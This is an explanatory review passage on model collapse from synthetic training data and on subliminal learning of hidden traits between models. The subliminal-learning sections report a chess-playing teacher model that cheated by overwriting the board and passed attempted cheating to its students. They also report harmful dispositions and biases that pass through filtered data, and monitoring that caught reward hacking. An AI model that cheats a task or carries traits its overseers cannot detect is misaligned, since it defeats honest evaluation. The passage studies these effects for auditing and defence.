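Dataset size explains only part of the benefit of accumulation. When the smallest model trained on purely synthetic sets that grew as fast as the accumulated ones, its loss in the fourth generation was 2.18, between the results for replacement and accumulation. But the improvement over the first generation may come largely from longer training, since one pass over four times as much text takes four times as many steps. In a test on a fifth of the stories, training for three passes instead of one lowered the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99.

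A model's outputs can also become less varied while its loss stays stable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with an image model trained on photographs of faces. Under accumulation, its loss rose slowly, and its new faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories. The model could still represent glasses, since it reproduced them when given a photograph that contained them, but it had become less likely to generate them.

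Kazdan and colleagues used larger language models, the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a collection of instructions and responses, and continued for ten generations. Again, the loss rose when new data replaced the old and stayed stable when it was added to the old.

They then tested whether the number of real examples or their share of the training set matters more. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples and found that both matter. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 synthetic ones lowered the loss on real data. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it. Some sets of purely real examples even gave a lower loss than mixtures that contained ten times as many real ones.

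This fits the idea that synthetic data can fill gaps in a small dataset but distort a large one. The generator had also trained on HelpSteer2, so it probably passed on information from real examples that the smallest mixtures lacked. The researchers kept every synthetic answer of up to 512 tokens without checking its quality. This may explain why their results look worse than those of Kang and colleagues, who found that pre-training is faster when a third of the data is rephrased text.

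### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. They then predicted what would happen to future models pre-trained on web data, giving more weight to studies with realistic conditions.

| Definition of collapse | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
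|---|---|
| The loss on real data rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| The loss rises at all compared with training on real data | No separate forecast |
| The loss grows without limit over generations | Will not happen |
| The variance of the output shrinks towards zero | No separate forecast |
| The scaling law changes, for example so that more data help less | May happen |
| Whole clusters of the real data disappear or blend together | Will happen to some extent |
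| Rare data disappear | Will happen to some extent |
| Models produce things that never occur in real data | No separate forecast |

Researchers who define collapse differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. When Alemohammad and colleagues added synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones, a standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They concluded that the model had degraded, since it was worse than one trained on real images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulating data had prevented collapse, since the error had stopped growing.

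Schaeffer and colleagues also show how easily one kind of failure can pass for another. In the shrinking bell curve, the expected distance between the latest distribution and the original grows without limit, and a reader might blame the vanishing tails. For one variable, the squared distance (the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to become the other) is

$$W^2=(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_0)^2$$

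The first term measures the drift of the mean, and the second measures the change in spread. Schaeffer and colleagues blame the drift and mistakenly write that the second term tends to zero. It tends to $\sigma_0^2$ as $\sigma_t$ shrinks to zero. Its average over all runs tends to $2\sigma_0^2$, because the average variance stays constant while the average standard deviation goes to zero.

Their conclusion still holds after the correction. The second term stays bounded, while the expected squared drift grows by $\sigma_0^2/M$ each generation, so only the drift can make the expected distance infinite. But that expectation depends on rare runs in which the variance becomes very large. In a typical run, the lost spread eventually adds about as much to the squared distance as the drift does.

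### How realistic is the replace regime?

Schaeffer and colleagues base their forecast on how companies train large models. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, and developers are getting better at filtering. As synthetic text is added to the web, the human share falls, but the human text remains. Schaeffer and colleagues call the replace regime highly unrealistic because developers don't discard existing web data after training a model.

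They also point out that studies rarely consider how long collapse would take. If each generation learns only word frequencies from $D$ samples of the previous generation's output, the expected number of generations until a single word remains is proportional to $D$ times the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But rare words and facts disappear much sooner.

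The forecast covers pre-training, but post-training is often closer to the replace regime. In reinforcement learning, a model typically trains on its latest responses. These are then discarded, so protection against collapse has to come from the rewards or from regularly returning to an earlier model.

### Can one synthetic example in a thousand cause collapse?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. They also study linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture in which a fixed share $p$ of the examples is synthetic. The synthetic examples follow slightly wrong coefficients, and $c^2$ measures how wrong they are. With $n$ examples in total, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ much larger than $d$, the error is approximately

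$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below $p^2c^2$ unless the synthetic share shrinks or the synthetic data improves. Dohmatob and colleagues call this plateau strong model collapse and say that even one synthetic example in a thousand can cause it.

The formula also implies that one synthetic example in a thousand can have little effect. Suppose $\sigma^2=1$ and $c^2=0.1$. If 10 per cent of the data are synthetic, the floor is 0.001, and the two terms are equal at 1,000 examples per coefficient. If 0.1 per cent are synthetic, the floor is one ten-millionth, and the terms are equal only at 10 million examples per coefficient. The warning may therefore never matter for a finite dataset, although it is correct for unlimited data.

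Their results also imply that synthetic data can help while the dataset is small, even if they hurt once it is larger. In the example with 10 per cent synthetic data, discarding the synthetic examples would remove the floor but leave 10 per cent less data, so it becomes worthwhile only above about 100 examples per coefficient. Kazdan and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemma, where synthetic examples helped only when real ones were scarce.

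Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory by training GPT-2 models on BabiStories, an imitation of TinyStories. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on the stories and used it to generate new ones from the same prompts. They then trained other models on data that was between 0.1 and 100 per cent synthetic. With moderate synthetic shares, additional text improved the models more slowly, but the runs did not establish a plateau. The researchers expect a plateau, or at least much slower improvement, with more data.

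They also found that synthetic data can harm larger models more. Among models trained only on synthetic stories, deeper ones had a lower loss up to about 10 billion tokens, but shallower ones did better beyond 30 billion, presumably because the deeper ones had learned the generator's peculiarities more closely.

The results of Dohmatob and Gerstgrasser are consistent with each other. The limit of 1.645 in the accumulate regime is a plateau, because the model never becomes better than the first one, however much data accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse because the error stays bounded. Dohmatob and colleagues would call it collapse because the same amount of real data would have brought the error close to zero.

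### What if new human text keeps arriving?

Both of these calculations leave out the fact that people keep writing on the web while the models that add text to it improve. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) includes both the new human writing and the improving models. In every round, a share $\alpha$ of the new data comes from the latest model and the rest from people, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

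For estimating an average, they calculated how quickly the squared error falls when the learner gives every example the same weight. If the synthetic share of the new data, $\alpha$, is below one half, the error after $t$ rounds falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$, the same rate as with purely real data. If $\alpha$ is above one half, the error falls in proportion to $1/t^{2(1-\alpha)}$, which is slower. The table shows what these rates mean for halving the error.

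| Synthetic share of new data | Rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 times as many |
| 75% | 4 times as many |
| 90% | 32 times as many |
| 100% | The error never falls |

The model therefore keeps improving with any fixed amount of new human data per round, but progress can become very slow. The plateau from *Strong Model Collapse* disappears because the synthetic data improve along with the models that produce them. In that paper's basic formula, by contrast, $c^2$ stays fixed however much data the developer collects. This assumption fits text that old models left on the web better than it fits text from new models.

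In the last row, where no new human data arrive, the error tends to 1.645. A learner that used only the original data would have an error that stayed at 1, so it would do better with less data. Amin and colleagues prove that weighting all the data equally is also not the best choice for some synthetic shares below 100 per cent.

Improvement can stop completely when a model has to learn a rare case. Suppose the training set has $n$ examples and one kind of example makes up $1/n$ of the data. The first training set may well omit that kind by chance, and then the model has to guess the answer. If the guess is wrong, the model repeats the mistake whenever it labels a later example of that kind, whereas a label from a person would correct it.

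Standard learning methods choose whichever answer fits most of the examples. If more than half the new labels come from the model, the wrong labels may outnumber the right ones forever. The wrong labels' lead behaves like a random walk that goes up with probability $\alpha$, the synthetic share of new labels, and down with probability $1-\alpha$. The chance that it rises at the first step and never returns to zero is $2\alpha-1$, or 50 per cent when three quarters of the labels are synthetic. The resulting error affects only one rare case, so a low average loss can hide this loss of tail information.

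Amin and colleagues also prove that other methods can learn the right answer however much of the data is synthetic, as long as some human labels keep arriving. One method compares each new label with what the previous model would have written. If the two differ, a person must have written the label, so the model's answer was wrong. This works because the example has a single correct answer and a single known model. On the web, a difference could also come from another company's model or from a person who is wrong.

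### Models that learn from one another

Most theories consider one model and its descendants, but real developers train on text from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a system as a network, with arrows running from each data source to the models trained on its data. A supply of human data, or a model that no longer changes, counts as a stable source. In each round, every other model retrains on new data from all the sources with arrows pointing to it.

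Wu and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error becomes unboundedly larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. They find that if a group of models doesn't learn from any stable source, even indirectly, it will collapse, and so will every model that learns from that group, directly or through others.

In one of their examples, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth trains on human data and the output of one of the three. The fourth model collapses too, even if most of its training data are human, because it picks up some of the other model's error. If a tenth of its data come from a model whose squared error grows by one unit per round, the fourth model's squared error grows by at least about $0.1^2=0.01$ units per round, which is hard to notice at first but continues without limit.

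Even a model trained entirely on synthetic text does not collapse if its teacher learns only from stable sources. Students in distillation are usually in this position, although they can still inherit their teacher's fixed mistakes. In another example, adding a single arrow makes the main stable source learn from its own student, and all five models that depend on it collapse.

Companies that keep training on human text give their models a stable source of data. The result is more worrying for small models repeatedly trained on one another's output, and for anyone who mixes that output into a larger dataset. The theory assumes that every source supplies at least a minimum share of the data in every round, so its prediction doesn't apply to a developer who stops using a bad source.

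### What does selection change?

The calculations so far assume that nobody checks the synthetic data. In 2024, Feng and colleagues made the case for checking in a paper whose title states that scaling up with synthesized data "requires verification". Each round of selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/b$, the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers it trained on, and $p$ is the share of correct answers at the start, the odds after $k$ rounds are

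$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=\left(\frac ab\right)^k\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.7$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, the share of correct answers rises to 95.5 per cent after one round and 99.5 per cent after two, so mistakes become rarer with each generation instead of building up. But a verifier can remove correct but unusual answers if it doesn't recognise them, which would speed up the loss of the tails.

*Escaping Collapse* (2025), by Amin and colleagues, suggests that even weak outside data can be enough to prevent collapse. Their analysis builds on boosting, a technique that combines many slightly useful predictors into an accurate one. In their experiments, focusing labelling on the hardest examples improved results. Dohmatob and colleagues are more cautious and write that the field still lacks a rigorous study of how well filtering and curation work.

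Selection by human preference has a different effect, because people choose what they like and not only what is correct. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analysed a loop in which people pick their favourites from a model's outputs and the next model trains on those. If people choose from many candidates, and an output with reward $r$ is $e^r$ times as likely to win as one with reward zero, then each round changes the model's distribution as follows:

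$$p_{t+1}(y)\propto p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}$$

The average reward rises in every round, and the outputs concentrate on whatever people like most. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often and people slightly prefer the first, by 0.5 points of reward. After ten rounds, the odds of the first style are $e^5$, or 148 to 1, so the second has almost disappeared even though many people may have liked it. This is collapse by the definitions that concern variety, but someone tracking only the average reward would see steady improvement.

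Real data can stop this process. In the example, if half of each training set is human text split evenly between the two styles, the first style's share settles at about 61 per cent.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested another form of repeated mixing, based on work by Ferbach and colleagues. In each round, a model trained on half real and half synthetic data, then wrote new labels for the synthetic half. This restored the normal benefit of adding more data, but it did consistently worse than training on the real half alone. The method also requires developers to know which half is real.

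### How much web text do models write?

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the 100 billion words a day from OpenAI's models are a thousandth of all the words that humanity produces. The figure dates from February 2024 and covers only one company. It also doesn't measure the share of new web pages that models write, because much of ChatGPT's output stays in private conversations, as do most of the words that people produce.

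Direct evidence shows that machine-written text has spread widely, but not how much of the web it makes up. Wu and colleagues cite studies that found it in web content, benchmark datasets and the work of crowdworkers hired to provide human judgements. Amin and colleagues also mention review sites and court documents.

Any estimate that relies on a detector also depends on the detector's error rates. Suppose that a detector flags 90 per cent of machine-written pages and 5 per cent of human ones. If it flags 10 per cent of the web, the actual share of machine-written pages is

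$$\frac{0.10-0.05}{0.90-0.05}\approx 5.9\text{ per cent}$$

If a detector flags 5 per cent of pages, those flags may all be mistakes, and there may be no machine-written pages. Error rates can also change when people edit a model's text or a new model writes differently, so the estimated share of machine-written pages can rise even if the true share has not.

Even an imperfect detector could be useful as a filter, as Drayson and colleagues propose. If 30 per cent of pages were machine-written, the same detector would reduce their share to about 4 per cent while discarding 5 per cent of the human pages. In the formula from *Strong Model Collapse*, this would lower the floor nearly fiftyfold if the remaining synthetic pages were no worse than the ones removed. However, the discarded human pages might not be a random selection. A detector that mistakes plain or formulaic writing for a model's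 would remove more of that writing than of other human text.

Developers can also keep copies of text from before chatbots became common, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already have them. These archives preserve rare facts and styles but contain nothing about later events. To cover those, developers need new text and some way of judging it.

### Has any deployed model collapsed?

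None of these papers reports collapse in a deployed model. The clearest failures they report occur in small models or simple statistical examples, usually after researchers have removed the original data. Large models trained on a lot of synthetic text, such as K2-Horizon, are also evidence against the more extreme warnings. However, training on text from carefully chosen generators is very different from repeatedly training models on model output without controls.

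A gradual loss of rare information would be much harder to notice. New models usually differ from old ones in size, design and training data, and improvements in reasoning could easily outweigh a few forgotten facts in an average score. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of this loss and warn that it may do the most harm to groups whose language or circumstances are already rare in the data. To measure the loss, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with machine-written web pages and one without, and compare them on rare facts and styles.

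## Which hidden traits and habits pass between models through their text?

Repeated training on model output can lose information, but a model trained on another model's text can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. Some, such as a stock opening line, are easy to see, while others leave no trace that a reader could find. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model trained only on number sequences from another model can acquire that model's preference for a particular animal.

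### A love of cats in three-digit numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and describe its steps:

1. Give a chat model a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Have it continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every continuation that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
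4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the prompt about cats.
5. Ask this student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, though in Qwen it worked only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues got it to work for more animals, including wolves. The untrained Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 50.4 per cent for the best student in the standard set-up.

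According to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traits in the original experiments passed through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Harmful dispositions can pass this way too, so a student model may learn to misbehave from data that contain no misbehaviour.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

Fine-tuning on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers regardless of which model wrote them. Researchers therefore train a control student on text from a teacher without the trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues used such controls in *Beyond Owls* (2026) to test whether more complicated traits can pass from teacher to student.

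One teacher model had learned to count letters in a string of words. A filter removed anything about counting or spelling from its student's training data, leaving 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions. Another teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board, against a computer opponent it could not beat otherwise. Its students trained on 100,000 number sequences.

| Trait | Untrained model | Control students | Students | Teacher |
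|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters counted correctly | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 97.6% |
| Chess games with attempted cheating | 10.9% | At most 7.3% | 58.3% | Nearly all |

The chess result averages three students that played only 64 games each, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

However, the chess students learned from more than the teacher's text. At each position, they learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the one token that appears in the text. A developer can do this when distilling its own model, but model-written pages collected from the web don't include these probabilities.

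A third teacher was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained with the probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Students trained on the text alone needed 4.5 million sequences and still reached at most 17.0 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues had also kept only the half of the teacher's sequences that were most characteristic of it, so an ordinary dataset would probably transmit less.

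The hardest task was to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. A student trained only on the sampled text learned to answer with four numbers, but the numbers were no better than guesses. Other students matched the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, and their predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher.

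### Why copying one output changes others

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this is possible. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that learning the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's output on some unrelated input responds to each parameter. The teacher's output on that input then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, using squared error and a learning rate $\eta$, its own parameters change by

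$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The product $\Delta\cdot\delta$ is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves with that change whenever the student's and teacher's outputs on the unrelated input differ. If $\Delta$ was a small training step towards the trait, the student moves towards the trait too. The argument doesn't require the input to be related to the trait.

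A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Both start at zero, the model's preference for cats is $a$, and its output on number prompts is $a+b$. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises $a$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student trained to copy only the number output raises both parameters equally until each is 0.5, which gives it half of the teacher's preference for cats. If the student were a different model whose number output was $b-a$, copying the teacher's output of 1 would move $b$ to 0.5 and $a$ to −0.5, and its preference for cats would fall.

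The proof covers a single small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof does not guarantee that later steps still follow the teacher once the models have moved far from their common starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on random noise, yet it recognised 55 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

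On average, 78 per cent of the student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the digit-recognition component from each step, the student copied the three outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent. This required knowing which trait to look for. Another proposed remedy, which doesn't require this knowledge, is to keep the student close to its original outputs early in training, but it left accuracy at 49 per cent.

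### What the student learns

The theorem doesn't explain why Qwen picks up a preference for cats but not one for giraffes. Blank and colleagues found that the system prompt acts on the teacher much like a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal values as it processes text. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

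This account also predicts which traits will pass. The researchers added the vectors for 16 animals directly to the untrained model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change its stated preferences, and none of these four preferences passed to students.

A single vector probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Dubiński and colleagues optimised one directly for counting letters, and it raised accuracy to 48.8 per cent. Their best student reached 59.8 per cent after training on unrelated text. For that result, they adjusted only the attention layers of both teacher and student. This student could also sometimes count beyond ten, the highest number in the teacher's training data, while the model with the vector never could.

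### Teachers and students from different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when a Qwen model trained on numbers written by GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with letter counting. A student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5 per cent after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, against 9.3 per cent for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent. The two-parameter example suggests that transfer fails because the same numbers can require quite different changes in a different network.

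The theorem shows that shared starting parameters are enough for some transfer, but not that they are necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the models must have in common. They fine-tuned small open models to prefer an animal, had them write numbers, and trained students on the numbers under many settings. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain over a matched control in those cases.

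| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between different models through data made up only of numbers, but the effect is usually weak. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models (the family in the first four rows) often came after training long enough to harm the student's general use of language.

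By contrast, on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes, passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the training signal included the teacher's probabilities for words such as "bear", even though those words never appeared in the text. Tang and colleagues also removed animal names from a version of this signal that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens. Transfer then fell sharply, and almost none remained from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 410 million.

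### How fragile is the effect?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original parameters and training small added matrices. A number called the rank sets the size of these matrices. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They concluded that the transfer is an unstable artefact of LoRA.

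Lawrence Feng disputes this in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026). Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at one learning rate, but smaller ranks need a higher one. After Feng and collaborators tuned the rate, preferences passed between models at every rank with 250,000 examples, and full fine-tuning came close as the number of examples grew to 1 million. Having more distinct examples mattered more than repeating them, since training on 10,000 examples 40 times never matched training on 25,800 examples twice.

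A technical fault may have contributed to the earlier failures. Blank and colleagues used one random seed for all their roughly 30,000 requests, a practice that Liu and Han found can reduce the variety of generated text. In their data, the first number in each response was about as varied as a random choice among 100 values, compared with nearly 800 in Feng's data.

Nief and colleagues' finding that transfer can depend on context is harder to dismiss. In one of their tests, a student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default prompt. This makes transfer less reliable, but a developer could also test a student under the wrong prompt and miss a trait that appears under another.

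### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

Models can also share visible habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined models from several developers, including Google, Alibaba and Mistral, and argued that they give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the answers to a request for a metaphor about time supposedly fell into just two clusters.

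Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the metaphors. They plotted and clustered the answers and had a language model label what each one compared time to, and none of these methods supported the claim of two clusters. They also object to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two people who both write metaphors about time will produce more similar texts than one person writing about time and another about tax law, even if they have nothing else in common. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They found that better prompting reliably made the answers more varied, contrary to the original paper's conclusion that the remedy has to come from training.

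If part of the similarity is real, it could come from shared human text, preference training or shared synthetic text. Shared human text would make base models similar before any post-training, and some overlap is very likely because developers draw on the same web archives. Preference training would make models more alike than their base versions were. Shared synthetic text would make students of one teacher model resemble one another more than students of different teachers. Sharing of synthetic text is also plausible, since DeepSeek's pre-training data included answers written by OpenAI's models, and the K2 Team used an OpenAI model to write part of its corpus.

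Preference training has the clearest mechanism, because even a mild preference can crowd out alternatives when training applies it repeatedly. This explains why one model becomes less varied, but doesn't by itself explain why several companies' models would settle on the same answers. The models might converge if the companies' raters had similar tastes, or if human text had already made the same answers the most likely ones. A combination of shared text and preference training therefore seems the most likely explanation, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models with one factor changed at a time. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because hidden signals pass only weakly between unrelated models, whereas any student model can copy the phrases its teacher uses most.

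### What filtering for content can remove

A content filter can remove anything visible in a single example, such as a mention of cats, a false statement or instructions for a crime, but it can't reliably remove a pattern that exists only across many examples. Tang and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing every number in a dataset with a random one, keeping only how often the biased teacher chose each first number. These random lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Earlier work found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so their order matters more in some models than in others.

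Hidden traits are harder to remove from ordinary prose than from numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) builds on work by Draganov and colleagues, who had biased models write concise answers to general questions and then removed every explicit reference to the bias. The bias still passed between model families such as Gemma and GPT. Neither word searches nor language models could reliably filter it out, even when the models were told what the bias was.

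Jürß and Liò therefore looked at whole datasets. They converted each answer $a$ into a list of numbers $\phi(a)$ that represents its meaning, subtracted the same representation of an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences over all $n$ answers:

$$\Phi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\phi(a_i)-\phi(a_i^{\text{clean}})\right]$$

Averaging many answers reveals shifts that are too small to detect in any one answer. If a bias shifts each answer by 5 per cent of the standard deviation between answers, a single answer is almost no evidence of it. But the average of 10,000 independent answers has 100 times less random variation than a single answer, so the same shift equals five standard errors.

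The result shows roughly what subject the bias concerns, but not whether the text favours or opposes that subject. For a dataset biased towards Catholicism, for example, the nearest words included "spirituality" and "religion". The test was easier than a real audit, because every answer came from a biased model and each dataset had only one bias.

Developers have published little about how they handle this risk. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that early training included transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The company uses monitoring tools to filter its supervised fine-tuning data. In a test, its monitoring of reinforcement learning reliably detected datasets known to cause broad misbehaviour and caught about 90 per cent of reward-hacking examples. But Anthropic "cannot rule out" causes of misalignment that leave no detectable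 sign in the data, so it also tests the finished model and monitors its use.

Tests of the finished model can miss a trait too. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but the model almost never produced the word in the first thousand steps because nucleus sampling excludes unlikely tokens. Measuring the probabilities directly would have shown the change much earlier.

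### What records of origin would add

The most useful record would name the exact model that wrote each part of a dataset, since an auditor could then compare the text with output from an unbiased version of that model. Jürß and Liò detected 97 per cent of the biases when they had a clean version of the teacher, but only 57 per cent when they had to use other models for comparison. The false alarm rate, measured on topics that were not involved, was 7 per cent with the clean teacher and 11 per cent with the other models.

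Records would also show whether the teacher and student share a base model, which is when hidden transfer is strongest. If they do, a developer could choose an unrelated teacher or test the student more thoroughly. If someone later found a fault in a teacher, the records would list every model trained on its text.

The traits a teacher model passes on depend on its prompt and training as well as on which model it is. Tang and colleagues taught models to prefer bears by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. The teachers preferred bears about as strongly whether the statements about bears came at the start or the end of each document, but students acquired much less of the preference when the statements came at the start. Testing the teachers' behaviour would not have revealed this difference.

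Even complete records would not make every hidden signal detectable. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested a check that relies on knowing the models' starting weights. The check detected signals carried by a network's inner layers but missed those carried by the output vocabulary, which related models share. Developers usually have no such records for text collected from the web, so they would have to rely on averages over the whole dataset and tests of the trained model.
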